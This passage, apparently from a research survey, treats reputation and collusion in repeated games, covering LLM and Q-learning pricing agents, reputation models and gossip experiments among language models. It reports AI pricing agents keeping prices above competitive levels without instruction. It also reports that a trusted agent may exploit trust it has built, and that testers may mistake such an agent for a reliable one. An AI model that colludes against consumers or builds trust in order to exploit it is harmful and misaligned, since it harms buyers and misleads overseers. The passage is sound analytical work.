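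The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when a rival changed its price by 0.10, a seller changed its own by about 0.01 in the same direction in the next round. Under the other prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several rounds. But in this market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.80 raises its profit for that round by about 11 per cent. If the rival then lowers its price by only 0.02, the cut was probably profitable. Expecting a price war may have restrained these sellers more than any retaliation they experienced.

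Keppo and colleagues tested the patience condition more directly by writing a discount factor (δ) into each seller's prompt. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition ten times. Two sellers with δ = 0.95 settled at a price of about 1.80, and two with δ = 0 settled at the competitive price of 1.47. A patient seller paired with a short-sighted one ended at 1.62, below the price for two patient sellers but above what the paper's model of permanent punishment predicts. When one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58, in line with the prediction that poor detection makes cooperation harder.

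A vaguer instruction had no such effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. The instruction is true of any discount factor below 1, including 0.99, so this result is not strong evidence against the theory.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakened with four sellers, whose price of 1.63 was 11 per cent above the competitive level. However, they used the competitive price for two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, which puts 1.63 about 23 per cent above it. The four sellers therefore priced about as far above their competitive level as the two patient sellers did above theirs.

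The harness around a model can also affect whether agents keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues studied a market with identical products, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and set one price per round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries and set probabilities over prices every 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price. Their prompts did not ask them to coordinate on high prices.

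### Strategy or poor learning

A seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to bring retaliation, or because it has never learned that a cut would raise its profit. Economists call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes spurious collusion among Q-learners, which settle on high prices because they never learn the value of undercutting. They have no reputation to protect and keep prices high by mistake, although the mistake is profitable.

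There are many ways to make this mistake. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) discusses Q-learners that have no memory, and so cannot retaliate, but still keep prices high when they explore too little. Conversely, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers fit a faulty model of demand, choose the best price according to that model, and end up with prices that are too high without any threats.

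Optimising for future reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. Bichler and colleagues matched seven standard learning algorithms against one another and against copies of themselves for ten million rounds. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that optimises cumulative reward, moved to the competitive price when it played itself. UCB, which favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain and does not plan ahead, stayed near the highest price allowed. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

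The forced price cut is the best evidence for genuine collusion, but *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that what looks like punishment may only be the algorithms returning to a resting price after a shock. In the 2020 experiment, however, both algorithms responded to a small forced cut by lowering their prices further before raising them again. This counts against that explanation, because algorithms that were only returning to a resting price would not be expected to move away from it first.

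*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* also discusses work by Epivent and Lambin, who found that the algorithms cut their prices when a rival raises its price, as well as when it lowers it. This is harder to explain, because a seller that wants to defend a high price has no reason to punish a rival for charging more and sending it customers. The algorithms may have learned to react to anything unusual. A rule of responding to every unexpected price with a low one still makes undercutting unprofitable, so the finding raises more doubt about why the algorithms learned the rule than about its effect.

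Later tests that calculate whether a price cut would be profitable have mixed results. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), the expected loss exceeded the expected gain for every possible price cut, whatever the state of demand. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a faster learning method that can reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. Learned punishments made every one-round departure unprofitable in 36 per cent of the simulations. In the rest, at least one departure was profitable, but the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

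The strategic explanation is fairly convincing for the original Q-learners, because their high profits largely disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed either memory or patience. Poor learning alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The explanation is less convincing for language models, which may also be repeating patterns from training text about price wars.

Lee's experiment in October 2026 gives the clearest reason for doubt. Four sellers played for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they earned 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. They earned 72 per cent with Google's Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek's model. With OpenAI's GPT they earned none, because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly level.

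In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini cut their prices after about half of a rival's new undercuts. From then on they did so only about one time in five, and many sellers never changed their price again. Their high prices could not have depended on regular retaliation, though the sellers may still have expected it.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, even that expectation could not have justified the price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in these four markets the price stayed there, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each earned less than half the profit it would have made in a permanent price war at the competitive price. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about fourteen times as much in that round.

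## Reputation built before an audience that learns

In the repeated games described so far, past conduct matters only because the players' strategies respond to it. In ordinary life, people also treat past conduct as evidence of what someone is like. Customers who see a trader take back faulty watches for a year draw conclusions about the trader's character, and the trader may behave well to influence those conclusions.

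Mailath and Samuelson distinguish two uses of the word "reputation". In what they call the interpretive approach, a theorist picks an equilibrium in which the players cooperate and describes them as maintaining a reputation for cooperating. The description adds nothing to the mathematics, and other equilibria of the same game involve no such reputation. In the adverse selection approach, the audience is unsure what type of player it faces, and a reputation is the audience's belief about that type. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict what the player will do. A player can manipulate these beliefs, and can build a reputation before anyone trusts it, then exploit that trust.

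### Imitating a firm that always works hard

Mailath and Samuelson's main example is the product-choice game. A firm serves a new customer every day and chooses high or low effort. The customer orders either a customised product or a standard one, without seeing that day's effort in advance. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
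| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer orders. If a customer thinks high effort has probability p, the customised product is worth 3p to her and the standard one is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. She therefore orders the customised product if p is above 1/2 and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. In a single round, the firm chooses low effort, the customer orders the standard product, and each gets 1.

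If the game repeats and later customers can see what the firm did before, a patient firm's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. In the equilibrium where the average is 1, customers ignore the firm's record.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a commitment type, a kind of player that always follows one fixed strategy whatever the payoffs. This type always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm, with the payoffs in the table, can imitate it. By Bayes' rule, each time customers see high effort, their belief in the commitment type becomes

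new belief = old belief ÷ probability they had given to high effort

A customer who orders the standard product must have thought the probability of high effort was at most 1/2. If the firm then works hard, customers' belief that it is the type that always works hard at least doubles. Starting from 1 per cent, six doublings take this belief through 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to 64 per cent. Once it is above 50 per cent, customers order the customised product even if they expect an ordinary firm to shirk. A firm that imitates the hard-working type therefore loses at most six days to standard orders.

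The imitating firm earns 0 on each lost day and 2 on every other day. At worst, the lost days all come at the start, which leaves an average of 2δ⁶ per day, or about 1.88 at δ = 0.99. An ordinary firm could always switch to imitation, so its payoff in any equilibrium must be at least this high, and the equilibrium that pays 1 no longer exists.

| Initial belief in the commitment type | Most days lost | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 |
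|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A guarantee below 1 adds nothing, because the firm can get at least 1 by never making an effort. But a patient firm gains a great deal if customers even faintly suspect that it might be committed to good work. That suspicion gives it a reason to work hard, even though its payoffs don't reward effort for its own sake.

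The result is about payoffs and does not imply that an ordinary firm works hard every day in equilibrium. As Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* of a game theory course at MIT, the firm's record only has to lead customers to expect high effort. They need not believe that the firm is committed to it. An agent can therefore get the full benefit of a reputation while its audience remains unsure of its motives.

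### The general bound and what the audience must see

The action that a player would most like to commit itself to publicly is its Stackelberg action, and its Stackelberg payoff is what it earns if others then respond in their own best interest. For the firm these are high effort and 2. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result for a long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least

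(1 − δᴷ) × worst payoff + δᴷ × Stackelberg payoff

Here K is the largest possible number of lost rounds, which depends on the initial belief but not on δ. As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches the Stackelberg payoff. This prediction is much sharper than that of the folk theorem, which allows a patient player many different payoffs. The bound also holds if the opponents consider many other unusual types possible, as long as the Stackelberg type is among them.

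A firm might do even better with a reputation for working hard on two days out of three, chosen at random. Customers would still order the customised product, and the firm would average 2⅓. But this record is harder to distinguish from the even odds at which customers become indifferent. If customers initially give this type a probability of 1 per cent, Mailath and Samuelson's method allows for about 81 lost days on average instead of six. Only an extremely patient firm can therefore count on gaining from a reputation for being mostly reliable. At δ = 0.99, imitating this type guarantees only about 0.71, while at δ = 0.999 it guarantees 2.17, more than the firm could be sure of by working hard every day.

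Levine and Fudenberg's theorem needs to be modified if opponents can't always see what the player would have done. Suppose customers choose between buying and staying away, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. When a customer stays away, neither that customer nor the next one learns anything about the firm, so even a firm that wants to build a reputation can't do so without a sale. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of this game in which nobody buys and the firm earns 0, even though customers think it might be committed to high effort.

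Limited records can also keep a patient seller from benefiting from a reputation. In Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose, but only a limited number of the seller's own past actions. Some equilibria then give the seller no more than its worst one-shot equilibrium payoff, however patient it is. Patience makes this worse because a very patient seller will work hard for even a slight chance of winning the next buyer's trust. Buyers' choices in these equilibria therefore respond only slightly to the seller's conduct, and later buyers learn little from those choices. Pei finds that a regulator can restore the seller's incentive to build a reputation by inspecting a small share of products and marking the good ones with certificates that sellers can't forge, but not by identifying only the bad ones.

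### The monopolist that fights at a loss

The first models of this kind dealt with a less attractive reputation. In the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978, a monopolist has branches in many towns and faces a different potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each sees what happened before. If one enters, the monopolist can give way and share the market, or fight with ruinous prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, leave some of the payoffs general. One set that meets their conditions is:

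| | Entrant | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Enters, monopolist gives way** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Enters, monopolist fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the monopolist has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. The same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length implies that it gives way in every earlier town too, so every competitor enters. Selten found this hard to believe, because the theory implies that even if the monopolist had already fought a hundred entrants, the next one should expect no resistance.

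Kreps and Wilson assume that entrants see a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. Suppose this chance is 1 in 10. The last entrant stays out only if it thinks the probability that the monopolist is strong is above 1/2. With two towns left, the threshold is 1/4, because even an ordinary monopolist may fight to influence the last entrant. The threshold is 1/8 with three towns left and 1/16 with four. Since 1/10 is above 1/16, everyone stays out until three towns remain. In a chain of 1,000 towns, the monopolist faces no competition in the first 997.

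The entrant in the third-last town enters. A strong monopolist fights, and an ordinary one fights with probability 1/3, so the total probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. A fight raises the belief that the monopolist is strong to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which makes the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. In equilibrium that entrant stays out half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the monopolist. This equals the cost of the fight, so an ordinary monopolist is willing to randomise. If entrants initially thought that only 1 monopolist in 1,000 was strong, they would stay out until nine towns remained.

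An ordinary monopolist loses money in every fight, and its payoffs don't reward toughness. It still has an instrumental objective of seeming to enjoy fighting. An observer of the first 997 towns couldn't detect this objective, because nobody enters and nobody fights. The ordinary monopolist would begin to act differently from the strong one only near the end.

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions with a model in which entrants suspect that the monopolist may be following a simple rule of always fighting or always sharing. As these suspicions become very small, fighting remains an effective deterrent, but the probability that a fight happens goes to zero. They cite government studies of ocean shipping early in the twentieth century, which found that companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but add that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later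 entrants.

Which reputation is worth having depends on which types the audience considers possible. Wolitzky notes that a small chance of a monopolist that always gives way would change nothing in the chain-store game. By choosing the commitment types, theorists can support a wide range of outcomes in finitely repeated games. Levine and Fudenberg's bound is less sensitive to the choice of types, but it still requires the audience to consider the Stackelberg type possible.

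An audience may also learn about the agent from other sources, such as leaked accounts. Mailath and Samuelson add daily outside signals of the firm's type to the product-choice game. If each signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a very patient ordinary firm can still count on a payoff of about 1.77. At 30 per cent, the guarantee falls to about 1.02, hardly better than the one-shot payoff. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, find something similar for a chain store with a very long future. The monopolist can deter entry even when entrants initially think it very unlikely to be tough, but only if the signals are not too informative or fighting is cheap enough.

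### Working for the next employer

A reputation can also replace a contract as an incentive. Suppose employers pay a manager a salary fixed at the start of each year, with no bonus for results. The contract gives the manager no reason to work hard this year, but good results may raise next year's salary. Bengt Holmström modelled such career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a paper that had circulated since 1982.

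In the model, a year's output is the sum of the manager's ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the manager's ability, not even the manager. Competing employers offer a salary equal to the output they expect, given past results. They can't observe effort, but they work out how much effort a manager at that stage would make and subtract it from output before judging ability.

Suppose the initial uncertainty about ability is as large as the yearly variation in luck. Employers then estimate ability by averaging their original guess with all the results so far, weighting each equally. An extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's salary by 1/2, the third year's by 1/3, the fourth year's by 1/4, and so on. With δ = 0.9 and a long career, these raises are worth 1.56 in total. An extra unit in the tenth year is worth only 0.53, and in the twentieth 0.32, because one more result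 changes little when employers already have a long record.

An extra unit of effort produces one extra unit of output, so effort is efficient up to the point where another unit would cost the manager 1. This manager works until another unit would cost 1.56 in the first year but only 0.53 in the tenth, and so works too hard when young and too little later. The early overwork doesn't fool anyone, but the manager can't give it up because employers expect it and would take lower output as a sign of low ability.

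Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the original paper's mathematics in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* without changing its qualitative results. Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Lecture 10* that effort never disappears if ability keeps changing at random, because employers always have more to learn about it.

The manager's incentive comes entirely from what employers will infer about the manager's ability. *Managerial Incentive Problems* concludes that this can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely the manager's gains from a reputation match the firm's financial gains. In the model the two match fairly well, because effort raises both output and apparent ability. Wolitzky describes a case from Scharfstein and Stein in which the two conflict. Smart financial advisers receive accurate information about which of two assets to buy, and less smart ones receive noisy information.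 If asset A is much more likely to be the right choice, an adviser who recommends B probably has noisy information. An adviser who wants to look smart may therefore recommend A despite having evidence for B.

### Reputations that fade

In the product-choice game, customers could see exactly how hard the firm had worked. Suppose they instead see only whether the product turned out well, which happens with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. According to Mailath and Samuelson, without commitment types the only equilibrium outcome is low effort every day, however patient the firm is. With a 1 per cent chance of a commitment type, a sufficiently patient firm is again guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2. But convincing customers takes longer, with up to about 81 lost days on average, and the guarantee exceeds 1 only if δ is above roughly 0.994.

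Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003; journal version 2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that reputations of this kind don't last. If the firm is ordinary, customers eventually become almost certain of that in every equilibrium.

The reason is that a firm with a very good reputation loses little by shirking once. Suppose customers are 99 per cent sure that the firm is committed to high effort, and expect an ordinary firm to shirk. One bad product lowers their belief only to about 98 per cent, since even a committed firm produces a bad one a third of the time. The firm therefore gains 1 by shirking and loses almost nothing. If it keeps shirking, though, the bad products accumulate and customers learn that it is an ordinary firm.

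If customers were certain that an ordinary firm would work hard, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad product. In the simplest equilibria, where behaviour depends only on customers' current belief, the firm would then have no reason to work, so customers could not keep trusting it. Cripps and colleagues prove that reputations fade in other equilibria too. With perfect monitoring, however, a reputation can last forever, because a single day of low effort reveals that a firm is ordinary.

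Reputation can fade despite the guarantee of nearly 2, because the guarantee is an average from the first day onward that gives little weight to the distant future. At δ = 0.99, the first 100 days account for 63 per cent of the total weight. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to current behaviour in a relationship that has already lasted many years. An agent's concern for its reputation may have been strong at first and then largely disappeared, even though its payoffs and patience never changed.

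Reputations can survive if the audience's uncertainty keeps returning. Wolitzky discusses models in which the firm's type occasionally changes, for example because it gets a new owner, so customers can never be sure of it for long. Reputations can also survive if customers have short memories. In a version of the product-choice game that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from work by Liu, each customer sees only the previous day's effort and starts out believing there is at least a 50% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. After a day of high effort, customers order the customised product and an ordinary firm shirks. This shows the next customers that it is not committed, and it then works hard with probability 1/2 each day until one day of high effort restores its reputation and it shirks again.

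This firm averages a payoff of 2, the same as it would get by working hard every day. Its payoffs therefore don't determine whether it will be reliable or will repeatedly build up trust and then exploit it. A tester who observed the exploitative firm only on days when it was working to restore its reputation could easily conclude that it was reliable.

### An audience with its own future to protect

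Customers who buy once need to predict only how the firm will act today. A long-term partner also has to consider how the other player will react to its own choice, and a good record may not reveal that. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the difficulty with a game much like this one:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

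Both players would do best with Top and Left in every round. The row player wants a reputation for playing Top, since the column player should then choose Left. But suppose the column player thinks the row player is ordinary with probability 0.8, committed to Top with probability 0.1, and a punisher with probability 0.1. The punisher plays Top as long as the column player alternates between Left and Right, and switches to Bottom forever if the column player stops alternating.

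If the column player keeps alternating, it averages 9.5. If it switches to Left in every round, it gets 10 per round from the ordinary and committed types but at most 1 from the punisher, for an average of at most 9.1. A patient column player therefore keeps alternating, and the row player averages 1.5 instead of 10. Playing Top for longer doesn't help the row player, because all three types play Top as long as the column player keeps alternating. The column player already expects Top, but it is unsure how the row player would respond to a switch to Left, and it never switches to find out.

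The row player therefore needs a reputation for how it reacts, which ordinary good behaviour doesn't build. Noise made the firm's reputation fade, but it can help here. If moves are sometimes misperceived, the column player will occasionally seem to break the pattern and can learn how the row player responds. It also helps if the row player might be a type that punishes the column player for failing to choose Left. By imitating that type, the row player gives the column player a reason to cooperate, but it also acquires an instrumental objective to punish.

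Two equally patient players can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky cites a game in which each player gets 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each may be committed to that action. If the probability of commitment is small and the players are patient enough, some equilibria give both almost nothing.

### When the right act looks bad

In all these cases the agent's payoffs conflict in some way with what its audience wants, and concern for reputation often reduces that conflict. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example where there is no conflict until concern for reputation creates one. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) sets out the argument and generalises it.

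Each day, a mechanic faces a new customer whose car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. Only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2, and a good mechanic has the same payoffs. If the customer stays away, both get 0. If everyone knows that the mechanic is good, there is an equilibrium in which every customer hires the mechanic, who always does the right repair.

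Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is bad and replaces every engine. They can see which repairs earlier customers got but not whether those were the right ones. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers stop coming once they think the chance that the mechanic is bad is above two-thirds, which takes eight replacements in a row.

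Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven worn-out engines in a row, and the eighth car also needs a new engine. If the mechanic replaces it, they earn 1 today and nothing ever again. If they do a useless tune-up instead, they lose 2 today but prove that they aren't the bad type, and can then earn 1 every day. The tune-up is the better choice for any discount factor δ above 3/4.

The eighth customer can foresee this. She would get a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever her car needed. Either way the repair would be right only half the time and worth −0.5 on average, so she stays away. A seventh replacement in a row would therefore lose the mechanic its customers, and a good mechanic will do a tune-up to avoid that. The seventh customer then stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic.

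This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but the mechanic's average payoff still goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. Patience, which helped the firm in the product-choice game, here makes the mechanic willing to do the wrong repair. The mechanic's stated payoff matches the customer's exactly, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The harmful objective, to avoid looking like a bad mechanic, comes from what customers can see and what they suspect.

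Ely and colleagues identify two main conditions for this result. Customers must be able to stay away, which stops the mechanic from producing further evidence, and any behavior that would attract them must risk looking like that of a bad type. A doctor or stockbroker may be in the same position. It doesn't help much if customers also think the mechanic might be committed to honesty, because when both suspicions are small, the outcome changes only if the honest type is far more likely than the bad one.

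Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A one-time customer has no reason to take a chance on a mechanic who has made seven replacements in a row, because only later customers would benefit from what she learned. A taxi fleet owner does have a reason, because she would benefit from it herself.

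## Reputation passed between strangers

A trader has a reason to deal honestly even with a customer who is passing through town and won't return, if she talks to other people and they consider what she says when choosing a stall. Researchers call it indirect reciprocity when people help someone because of how that person treated third parties. In direct reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, two partners rely on their own memories of each other, while indirect reciprocity relies on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's "collective memories".

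In the product-choice game, customers used the firm's record to guess its hidden type. In most models of indirect reciprocity, the record is just a label, good or bad, and it matters to a player only because of how others respond to it.

### The donation game

Most of this research uses the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to give up a payoff c so that a recipient gains a larger payoff b. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, everyone plays both roles many times but never meets the same partner twice, so a recipient can never repay a donor. A donor knows the recipient's record only with probability q.

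*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a version that Wedekind and Milinski ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. Donating cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. The students played under pseudonyms, and donors saw all of a recipient's earlier choices before deciding whether to give.

Suppose the members of a large group help everyone except people they know to be habitual refusers. Over one turn in each role, a member who helps pays 2 and receives 4, a net gain of 2. A habitual refuser pays nothing and receives 4 only from donors who don't know the record, which averages 4(1 − q). If q is 0.75, refusing earns 1, so helping is better. If q is 0.25, refusing earns 3, so helping is worse. In general, helping pays if

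b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b

With the Swiss payoffs, donors must know more than half of all records. This condition comes from Nowak and Sigmund and follows from the payoffs that *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives for indirect reciprocity. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) notes that it resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

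The condition leaves out delay. If a donor becomes a recipient in the next round and discounts that round by δ, the requirement becomes δq > c/b. At δ = 0.9, donors must know roughly 56 per cent of records instead of 50. With perfect records (q = 1), this is essentially the condition δ ≥ c/b that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves for players who alternate between the two roles.

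In a group where everyone else habitually refuses to help, a player who helps strangers with unknown records loses 2 each time and gets nothing back, so a good record has no value there. A group in which nobody helps is therefore also stable.

### How to judge a refusal

Nowak and Sigmund's rule for keeping records, image scoring, adds a point for each act of helping and subtracts one for each refusal. Suppose a stallholder refuses to lend change to a neighbour who never lends any. Her refusal is reasonable, but it lowers her score. Another stallholder, who sees only the score, then refuses her and loses a point too. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image as contagious under this rule, and it can spread until nobody helps anyone.

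A stallholder who wants to protect her score should lend to the neighbour anyway. With the Swiss payoffs and q = 0.75, lending costs 2, while a bad score would reduce the help she can expect on her next turn as recipient by 3. So image scoring gives her a reason to be generous to everybody, including people who never help. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes a dilemma in which players harm their own reputations if they withhold help from low scorers, but erode cooperation if they give to defectors.

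Most repairs take the recipient's label into account. A first-order rule looks only at what the donor did, a second-order rule also looks at the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation. With two actions and two labels there are 16 second-order rules, including these four:

| Rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
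|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, the stallholder can turn her neighbour away and keep her good name. According to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that once players make errors, image scoring is not evolutionarily stable, meaning a few players with a different strategy can spread through the population. A strategy based on standing can be stable. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined a much larger set of rules, and *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* reports that only 8 of the 2,080 rules could keep cooperation stable.

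A good rule must also let players recover, but not too easily. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) considers rules that assign labels with set probabilities and finds that helping must raise a bad player's chance of recovery, and that bad players should find it hard to recover simply by waiting while others act. The longer a bad label lasts, the more a player can expect to lose by refusing to help. If refusing raises the chance of a bad label by 20 percentage points and a bad label costs three donations of 4 francs, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 × 4 = 2.4 francs, slightly more than the 2 francs saved. If the label wore off after two missed donations, the expected loss would be only 1.6 francs, less than the amount saved by refusing.

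*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes a simpler repair, in which observers leave a donor's score unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad image. Another, by Roberts, keeps image scoring but lets donors choose whom to help. In his model, random pairing leads to cycles of cooperation and defection, while partner choice leads to almost full cooperation. Simple repairs may also suit people better, because many participants in experiments seem to judge only the action.

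All of these rules depend on somebody reporting what happened. In the model by Santos and colleagues, reporting slightly lowers the recipient's payoff, so everyone would rather leave it to others. Only stern judging and simple standing sustain cooperation under these conditions, and only if donors can tell in advance whether a recipient is likely to report. The players must also all judge by the same rule. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) let simulated players choose their own judging rules and copy whoever did well. These players reached at most 7 per cent of the cooperation achieved under the best imposed rule, and about 3 per cent in populations of more than 50.

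### Agents that learn what a label means

These evolutionary models give players a ready-made list of strategies. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents that learn only from their own rewards would also cooperate. Ten Q-learners, matched at random, played 200 prisoner's dilemmas in each of 10,000 episodes, while a central program assigned labels by stern judging. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, evolutionary models predicted about 70 per cent cooperation, but the learners cooperated hardly more than under a rule that labels everyone bad. When the benefit was ten times the cost, their cooperation reached about 40 per cent.

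Anastassacos and colleagues traced the failure to two coordination problems. First, learners must settle on how to use the labels. A 1 means "good" only once learners treat players with a 1 better, and a population could cooperate equally well by helping only players with a 0. Second, if no central program assigns the labels, the learners must also agree on how to assign them, and they earn no direct reward for judging well.

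When the researchers fixed two of the ten agents to cooperate only with good partners, the others reliably learned to do the same. The researchers also tried adding a reward for how well an agent's policy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to as much as 75 per cent, though the learners sometimes split over which label to favour. When the learners also had to assign the labels, fixing half the population produced only 30 per cent cooperation. Combining both remedies produced 80 per cent, and the learners then usually settled on image scoring.

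Later work suggests that the learners' design was partly responsible. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results in which 500 Q-learners learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but ended up defecting under image scoring and shunning. Cooperation rose sharply once enough agents treated partners differently depending on their labels, and stern judging required fewer such agents. Chiva Gil's agents saw their own label as well as their partner's, while Anastassacos and colleagues describe their learners' states as the partner's label alone. A Q-learner that can't see its own label has no table entry for the value of being in good standing, so it would struggle to learn that a good label is worth giving up some immediate reward. Chiva Gil found that both the state representation and the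 learning algorithm made a large difference.

Baker (2020), at OpenAI, took a different approach in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, training agents that shared random amounts of reward with one another. The amounts changed every episode and each agent received only a noisy reading of them, so agents had to watch how others behaved to tell friend from foe. Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, with no shared reward and no uncertainty.

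In one test, three agents took turns playing a prisoner's dilemma with the Swiss payoffs, and all three could watch every game. One trained agent sat out until the last round, when it played a fixed program for the first time. It defected much more often if it had seen the program always defect than if it had seen it always cooperate. In a harder test, agents had to remember an old partner as well as a known defector. They cooperated more with the partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but their behaviour was far from perfect. These tests show that agents used other agents' records, but not that an agent behaved better to protect its own.

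### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues ran the donation game with eight language models. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and never let the same pair meet twice. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

In the game without a fixed end, with a discount factor of 0.99, all four reasoning models donated in 0 per cent of rounds without gossip. With gossip, the average donation rates over five runs were 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 98 for o4-mini, 73 for Kimi-K2 and 69 for Qwen3. Rates for the last two varied widely between runs. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. The reasoning models also donated more as the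 discount factor rose. Agents that cooperated often wrote in their reflections that helping would build a good reputation and bring help from others.

This is good evidence for an instrumental objective. The models were never told to care about their reputation, and their behavior changed when Zhu and colleagues removed either the audience or future interactions. But the prompts described the gossip system and included an instruction to reflect on long-term payoff, so the models had less to discover than a Q-learner does.

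Cooperation also depended on how the gossip was worded. It dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 and didn't explain which was good. The Q-learners had failed to solve this same labelling problem, and ordinary language largely solves it because the models have already learned what praise means. Gossip was also fairly robust to lying. When two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else, the honest agents still earned more than the liars with most models.

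### CoopEval

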